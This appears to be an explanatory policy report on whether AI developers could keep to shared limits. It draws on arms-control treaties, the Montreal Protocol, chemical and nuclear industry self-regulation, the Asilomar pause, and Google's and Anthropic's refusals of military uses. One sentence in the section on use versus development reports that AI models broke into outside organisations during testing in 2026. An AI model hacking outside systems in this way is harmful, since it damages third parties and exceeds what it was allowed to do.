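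A second treaty in 1930 extended the limits on fleet size to cruisers for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaties, and the limits on fleet size ended two years later. The limits probably slowed battleship building while they lasted. But all five governments were short of money after the First World War, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for a huge fleet. Separate agreements also eased tensions in the Pacific. The first treaty would have been much harder to reach if each government had expected another battleship to pay for itself, as AI developers expect their next model to.

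### From limits on use to limits on development

In two of these cases, states kept making a weapon but refrained from using it. Their stockpiles may even have helped the restraint last by making retaliation possible. So if AI developers all keep a use restriction, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance, that would not show that they are racing less.

The use of a weapon in war is also easier to notice than research on it. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, and instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion. Many uses of AI leave no such evidence. A government could analyse its citizens' messages on its own computers without its rivals or even the company that supplied the model finding out. Verifying restrictions on such uses could be as hard as verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

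The line between developing AI and using it can also be blurred. A mustard gas shell normally stays in its warehouse until somebody fires it, but in 2026 AI models broke into outside organisations while companies were still testing them. A limit that begins when a model is released to customers comes too late if the model can do harm during training or testing.

Limits on capabilities would address development directly, but they have to cover the ways developers could get around them. If developers capped only the computing power they use for training, they might put more into better algorithms or into letting finished models reason for longer. The cap could still slow them down, just as the naval treaty probably saved money on battleships, but by less than its size would suggest. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argued that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too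 much on where to draw a single line and too little on Iran's goals. A developer determined to build superintelligence first would likewise look for ways to advance that a capability limit didn't cover.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow discovery of a breach can undermine pacing. Slow discovery is a bigger problem for limits on development than for limits on use. An army that suffers a gas attack can reply within days, but the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 17 years under the Biological Weapons Convention before a defector revealed it.

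## Do prohibitions last longer when they come with a shared benefit?

Most prohibitions that rival states have accepted offered them little beyond one another's restraint. Some agreements also offer a separate benefit, such as scientific cooperation, technology or money. That benefit can deter cheating only if a state would lose it by breaking the ban.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. Yet in 1957 and 1958, scientists from 12 countries worked there together during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme.

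Those 12 countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It allows only peaceful activity, according to the text reproduced in the National Science Foundation's *The Antarctic Treaty*. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, though governments may send soldiers to support research. The parties agree to allow freedom of scientific investigation and to exchange plans, scientists and results.

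The treaty also freezes the territorial claims. No country gives up its claim or recognises anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. A government could therefore no longer improve its legal position by building a base before its rivals did, which removed one motive for racing.

The treaty sets no penalties, but each country with a vote can send observers to any station at any time and fly over any area. Newer members earn a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica.

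The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties to the treaty. Any voting member has been able to call a conference to review the treaty since 1991, but none has. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty after their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area.

But countries have given up little by complying. Antarctica had little military value, and nobody in 1959 had a profitable way to mine it. The scientific cooperation also began before the ban, although an arms race could have ended it. Freezing territorial claims may have mattered at least as much as the vision of a continent for science, because it let rivals stop competing without conceding anything.

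### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals that the original agreement covered.

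A healthy ozone layer benefits every country, including one that keeps making CFCs. The shared goal therefore gave a selfish government little reason to comply, unless the country was large enough for its own cuts to make a difference. The United States was large enough, and its government estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs, even if other countries did nothing.

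Substitutes kept those costs down. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986. It had been researching alternatives, and limits on CFCs would create a market for them.

Poorer countries had less to gain and more trouble paying to switch. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover the added cost. China and India, which had stayed out until then, joined in 1991 and 1992.

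Members also stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later stopped selling to them. Staying out became more costly as more countries joined, because fewer trading partners remained. This could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country that expects most others to join does better by joining too.

Compliance was imperfect. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and other governments helped pay to close its CFC factories. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect this violation without entering a factory because CFCs spread through the atmosphere, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace.

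AI developers also have no equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A chemical company that gave up CFCs could sell another refrigerant to the same customers, but a developer that stops at a capability threshold has only a less capable model to sell.

### Nuclear power without nuclear weapons

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology under an international agency. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

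*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) traces how the benefit entered the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Many other countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Several of the objectors could have built one within about a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final text calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

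The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and that it also shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to persuading other countries to accept the treaty. Even on their account, the benefit was only loosely tied to compliance at first, since most major suppliers began to insist on non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear test in 1974.

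President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995. But many countries had reasons besides the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, including the cost of a weapons programme and the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

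The countries with the strongest motives to build nuclear weapons often stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, broke it or left it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, recalled that Iran, still a member, enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while insisting it had no intention of building a bomb. He conceded that the system had failed to stop several countries, but called it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

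The benefit can also undermine the ban, because civil nuclear work gives countries skills and materials that a weapons programme needs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civil assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. One of the studies they cite also found that countries that sign the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme, though this may be because countries that do not want the bomb are more willing to sign.

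This problem could be worse for AI, because techniques that make a model better at medical research may also make it better at designing weapons or building its own successor.

### When would a leader share and a laggard stop?

Stafford and Trager modeled two states competing to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that decides the contest. One state starts with a lead of G units of AI knowledge.

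1. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and has a probability ν of producing a discovery. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident, which costs both states λ.
2. Each unit of knowledge yields a benefit α per period. The states split this benefit if both have the knowledge, and the leader keeps all of it otherwise.
3. Whenever a state advances beyond anything known so far, there is a probability θ that it has reached transformative AI. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the loser pays κ.
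4. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays at G units. If either side breaks the deal, both return to competing permanently. The leader shares all but G units of its knowledge and is certain to win.

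Suppose α is 0.9, ν is 0.4 and the expected loss from accidents, λφ, is 0.25. Each unit the leader shares lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period and raises the laggard's by the same amount. If the laggard does no research, it saves 1 per period and reduces each side's expected loss from accidents by 0.25, but it gives up its chance of winning.

If the gap is small, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. If the gap is large, the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its knowledge to itself. In Stafford and Trager's example, where winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4, the laggard refuses the deal at a gap of one unit and the leader refuses it at three or more. Both accept only at a gap of two.

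This narrow range appears only under certain conditions. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal if ordinary advances in AI bring little benefit, but if they bring large benefits, no gap makes both sides cooperate. Higher stakes can make a bargain easier, because a leader with more to lose will concede more to avoid a race. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the leader refused to share at any gap.

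Sharing knowledge can also work where paying the laggard to stop would fail. As the leader pulled further ahead, it would fear the laggard less and eventually stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the money. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Letting the laggard use finished AI models without learning how they work would be more like paying it, since the leader could cut off access once it was safely ahead.

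Some bargains in the model hold even when one side cannot monitor the other. If the leader cannot detect secret research, the laggard may still decide against it because its cost and the risk of accidents outweigh the chance of winning. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. But a leader that made no discoveries for a while might have nothing left to share, and the laggard could not tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating.

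The model is only limited evidence that such a deal would work among AI developers today. It has only two competitors, and both know the size of the gap between them. Leads among American companies often last only weeks, so a company in second place might well prefer its chance of winning to a guaranteed supply of older techniques. The deal also restrains only the laggard. The leader continues its research, and its choice between speed and safety is not part of the model.

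Sharing too much could create a different danger by closing the gap between the leader and a laggard. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a weak laggard, or one only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back from deploying a risky technology while it is behind. If a bargain let it catch up, it might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### The Baruch Plan

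In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a ban on atomic weapons and a vision of peaceful atomic science. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), reproduced by Atomic Archive, says that atomic science could be "a giant help to humanity". Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license the rest and promote peaceful uses. It would also lead the world in atomic research, so that it could recognise misuse. Once an adequate system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how.

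Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no country should be able to veto it. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then consider controls. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

Neither side could safely go first. Under Baruch's staged plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process with this information in hand. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before they had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found it hard to imagine inspections that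 would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

The argument over sanctions may have mattered less than it seemed. Critics pointed out at the time that, whatever the rules on vetoes, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise.

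It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal. Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that he agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection, but only after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for omitting it. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told Baruch's aide that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had also lost hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda.

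On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it soon failed. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

In Stafford and Trager's model, both sides know how far apart they are. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the size of the gap. Many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years, so they saw little need to make concessions. Stalin thought he could catch up, so he had little reason to stop trying. Such a disagreement can prevent a bargain even when the real gap is the right size for one. American and Chinese AI developers could also misjudge the gap between them, since each side may know much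 more about its own unreleased models than about its rival's.

### What did the work?

| | Antarctic Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision** | A continent for peace and science | A healthy ozone layer | Peaceful nuclear power and eventual disarmament | Peaceful atomic energy under a world authority |
| **Benefit to members** | Shared research and frozen claims | Trade, plus payments to poorer countries | Civil nuclear technology | Civil technology, once controls were working |
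| **Cost of complying** | Low | Moderate, and falling with substitutes | Low for most, high for states that felt threatened | Very high for both superpowers |
| **Inspection** | Any station, at any time | National reports and measurements of the air | IAEA visits, at first mainly to declared sites | International management and inspection |
| **Penalties** | None set | Trade limits on outsiders | UN sanctions in some cases | Swift punishment without a veto |
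| **Result** | In force since 1961 | In force since 1989 | In force since 1970, with one announced withdrawal | Never took effect |

The results correlate most closely with how much countries had to give up to comply. None of the three successful agreements required a great power to give up a weapon it relied on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and it has been least effective at restraining countries that badly wanted the bomb.

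Inspection and penalties are less closely related to the outcomes. The Baruch Plan proposed the harshest penalties of all and was never adopted, while the Antarctic Treaty has lasted more than 60 years without any. This does not show that penalties are useless or harmful, because governments ask for tough enforcement when they expect a strong temptation to cheat, and agreements are hard to reach in those cases anyway.

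The best evidence that adding a benefit helps comes from governments that changed their minds. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after rich countries agreed to help pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and many countries objected to a bare ban on spreading nuclear weapons until the superpowers added a promise of access to civil nuclear technology. Other things changed too, such as the growing threat of trade limits, but in both cases the benefit addressed the governments' stated objection. The evidence that a vision alone helps is much weaker, since the Baruch Plan failed even though its vision was as ambitious as the others.

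Even a promised material benefit doesn't guarantee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention promises the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology, in almost the same words as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Soviet Union violated it for years. Countries have also refrained from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945 without any such promise in return.

Four cases are too few to separate this many explanations, especially when easy compliance and success occur together. All four are also famous, three of them because they worked. The Baruch Plan is a poor comparison for how long bans last because it never took effect. A fairer test would start from a full list of prohibitions, including forgotten ones, and compare those with and without a shared benefit when the temptation to cheat was similar. Even that could mislead, because negotiators may add benefits mainly to bans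 that are hard to get accepted. Bans with benefits might then fail more often even if the benefits helped.

For AI developers, complying with a limit on capabilities could be almost as great a sacrifice as giving up the bomb seemed in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after an attack, whereas the strategic value of better AI has no obvious ceiling. AI is also a major commercial technology already, and it is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A shared benefit would have to be large to compensate, and developers would have to lose it if they broke the limit. Safety research that anyone can read would not meet that second condition. Access to a jointly owned computing centre might work if developers could not easily buy the same computing power elsewhere and the centre did not simply help them build more capable models sooner.

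## Have competing companies and scientists outside AI kept to shared limits?

Unlike rival states, competing companies answer to a government that can punish all of them. They also risk mainly money and customers, as AI developers do. The best-measured case is Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental rules that the American chemical industry wrote for itself.

### The chemical industry's promise

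In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the chemical industry as a whole. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Members graded their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

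In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, using reports that 3,606 American chemical facilities made to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that did not. From 1990, members also improved slightly more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so the programme may not have done any harm, but King and Lenox found no sign that it helped.

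The industry as a whole became cleaner, and its emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, the average yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. They also warned that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make those members look dirtier.

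Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for other differences between companies that joined the programme and those that did not. They relied partly on the fact that a company joins with all its plants. In an example from an earlier draft of the study, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, which would also bring the owner's Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey would probably not directly cause any later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution.

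They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this is equal to losing three to four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no difference. In the few analyses that showed an increase, it was 7% to 9% for air pollution relative to plant size.

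The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66.

A company's own interests may explain why the programme did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion injures a company's workers and stops its production, so members already had a reason to learn from each other how to prevent explosions. Cutting legal emissions costs money and mostly benefits the neighbours. AI developers might similarly share methods for preventing embarrassing failures but not slow down for the public's sake.

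### How weak members gain from a shared good name

A chemical company with a poor record can benefit from joining a respected programme if outsiders cannot tell its members apart. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A careful company has less reason to make an effort because it shares the credit with every other member. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, but they saw no rush of dirty companies joining or clean ones leaving in later years.

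Membership seems to have brought some benefits. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that federal workplace safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members, and that those visits may have been more lenient.

The industry's reputation also improved. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how 92 accidents affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. Most of the improvement came from investors reacting less to accidents at member companies, but the shares of non-members benefited as much as those of members.

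Investors may have had good reason to be calmer, since members opened their plants to visitors, improved their emergency response and perhaps had fewer accidents. The association also spent millions on advertising. A trade association can protect its members by improving their reputation, whether or not they pollute less.

### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox hoped that independent checks would make the programme work. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that a federal report had credited their research with helping to improve the programme. The association introduced a new management system and, from 2005, required members to have it certified by an outside auditor.

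Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

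One possible reason is that an auditor who certifies a management system checks whether a company has the right procedures, not how much it pollutes. Evaluators at an AI company could have the same problem if they checked only whether it followed its own safety policy, and that policy didn't limit how fast it developed AI.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the utilities' chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session each year. The industry's mutual insurer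 also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs a utility money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO with its power to close a reactor. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO can also embarrass managers. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then harshly criticised the owner's management, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

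The political scientist Joseph Rees told this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Reactors did run better. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

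INPO deserves some of the credit, particularly for training and for spreading lessons between plants, but nobody can say how much. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running, and some of the weakest plants closed. Rees's evidence therefore shows how INPO put pressure on a badly run plant more clearly than it shows what that pressure achieved.

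The system has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that INPO and the NRC had both missed for years.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists compete for discoveries and prizes, so they too have a reason to ignore a limit that slows them down. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

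In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere, in a published letter, to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria. The scientists urged caution, but not a pause, for experiments with other animal DNA.

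The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have violated it. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists continued to postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments.

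Official rules soon took over. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. A scientist who broke them could lose funding, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980. Compliance was voluntary for companies.

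The NIH guidelines affected how rival scientists worked but did not stop them from racing. In 1977, soon after the guidelines came out, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing with a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin, and they used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved carrier. When the race moved on to human insulin, the guidelines required the strictest containment for natural human DNA, so the Harvard group took its experiment to a military laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company, and its academic partners instead built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines treated synthetic DNA more leniently, and Genentech's side won in 1978.

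The original pause succeeded under favourable conditions. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most depended on public money, and nobody was close to selling a product. Waiting seven months was a small sacrifice, especially as everyone expected the meeting to settle what they could do next. A secret programme would have escaped notice, and in the same years the Soviet Union was adding genetic engineering to its biological weapons work.

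### The Bermuda Principles and the genome race

Unlike the pause, a later agreement among geneticists set out what they wanted to achieve together rather than what to avoid. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990, aiming to read all human DNA by 2005. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that the human sequence should be free for anyone to use. Laboratories would automatically release every stretch longer than about 1,000 DNA letters, preferably within 24 hours.

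These Bermuda Principles removed one motive for racing within the project, since no laboratory could gain by keeping its data to itself. The project also divided the genome among its laboratories to avoid duplicate work. The main funders supported the shared vision by making rapid release a condition of their grants. Even so, some participating countries at first wanted to give their own companies early access to the data, and other members of the project had to persuade them not to.

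In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome in three years. It planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes. Celera had never accepted the Bermuda Principles and did not depend on the Human Genome Project's grants. It could download the project's data every day and combine them with its own, while the project had no similar access to Celera's data.

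The public project responded by speeding up. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the project. In the autumn the project moved its completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, then in 1999 moved the draft up to spring 2000. It had planned to produce finished sequence from the start, but now it would produce an incomplete version first. Talks on working with Celera broke down in early 2000, largely over access to data. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House that June and published them separately the following February.

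The shared vision therefore restrained the laboratories that had already accepted it, but not their rival. It also gave the Human Genome Project a reason to hurry, because the project's leaders feared that Celera, a private company, would control the genome if it finished first. AI developers could reason the same way about their rivals. Haste did little harm here, since an error in a draft sequence could not cause a disaster and the project corrected its draft by 2003. The public may have benefited from getting the data sooner.

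### Conditions that AI developers share, and those they lack

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both had a reason to act together because each industry shared a reputation, but the chemical companies' programme, unlike the utilities', left pollution unchanged or worse. So a shared reputation is probably not enough to ensure that joint action reduces harm. If people blame the whole AI industry for one company's accident, AI developers may come to share a reputation too, and they could then choose to invest in public relations instead of safety.

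The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that outside checks are not enough either. INPO's inspectors can do more because a bad grade has consequences. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on it, considered a similar body for offshore drilling. He wanted it "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). AI companies' voluntary commitments, like Responsible Care, began without such backing.

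The small number of frontier AI developers is more encouraging. There are only a handful, while the American chemical industry had about 1,500 companies, most of them outside Responsible Care. But newcomers can make cooperation harder even in a small group. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, of INPO, said the organization had had little contact with some designers of new reactors, although trouble at one of their plants would hurt the whole industry.

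The greatest difference is that AI developers have more to lose from delay and openness than nuclear utilities did. James Ellis, a retired admiral who led INPO, pointed out in a presentation that nuclear utilities served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. They could let each other's engineers inspect their reactors without risking their customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets, so they would need inspectors from outside the industry. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs usually kept its customers, but an AI company that stopped work after a bad inspection could lose its place to a competitor.

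## What happened when AI companies refused certain uses?

The best-documented cases of AI companies refusing a customer both involve the US Defense Department. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 and published a list of applications it would not pursue. Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude in 2026, and the department labelled the company a risk to national security.

### Google's list of excluded uses

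Google had been helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after months of internal debate (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Days earlier, according to AP, it had confirmed that it would not renew the contract.

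The principles combined a positive vision with red lines. Google listed seven objectives, such as benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and staying accountable to people, and gave examples of welcome uses, such as predicting wildfires and diagnosing cancer. It then named four kinds of technology it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
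- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

These limits were open to interpretation. Even Project Maven might have been allowed under them, since software that labels drone footage is arguably neither a weapon nor a violation of accepted norms. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

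That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Google's rivals did not copy its list, and Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that autumn that they would keep supplying the military. Microsoft won the cloud contract a year later, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became a leading contractor on Project Maven.

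Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, almost six years and eight months after publishing it. In *Responsible AI*, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They also cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. One would expect a company that felt pressure to race to cite competition, although Google may also have wanted defence contracts for their own sake.

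The positive half has lasted longer, though its content has changed. In the same update, Google replaced the seven objectives with a shorter set, which Google (2025) summarised as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. A year later, Google (2026) still described these principles as guiding its work, so the company has had a published vision for more than eight years.

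The vision outlasted the list because an aim such as benefiting society rules out very little and is easy to keep, whereas the ban on weapons excluded a large customer. Google also lost none of the benefits it hoped for from AI when it dropped the ban. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country that stayed outside the limits lost trade.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The department accepted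 these terms for some time and gave the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

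On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were understandable but that he had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

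Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally applied the supply-chain-risk label on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had never applied the label to a domestic company before.

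### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. One of the laws covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one. She concluded that the government had mainly wanted to punish the company for criticising it in public.

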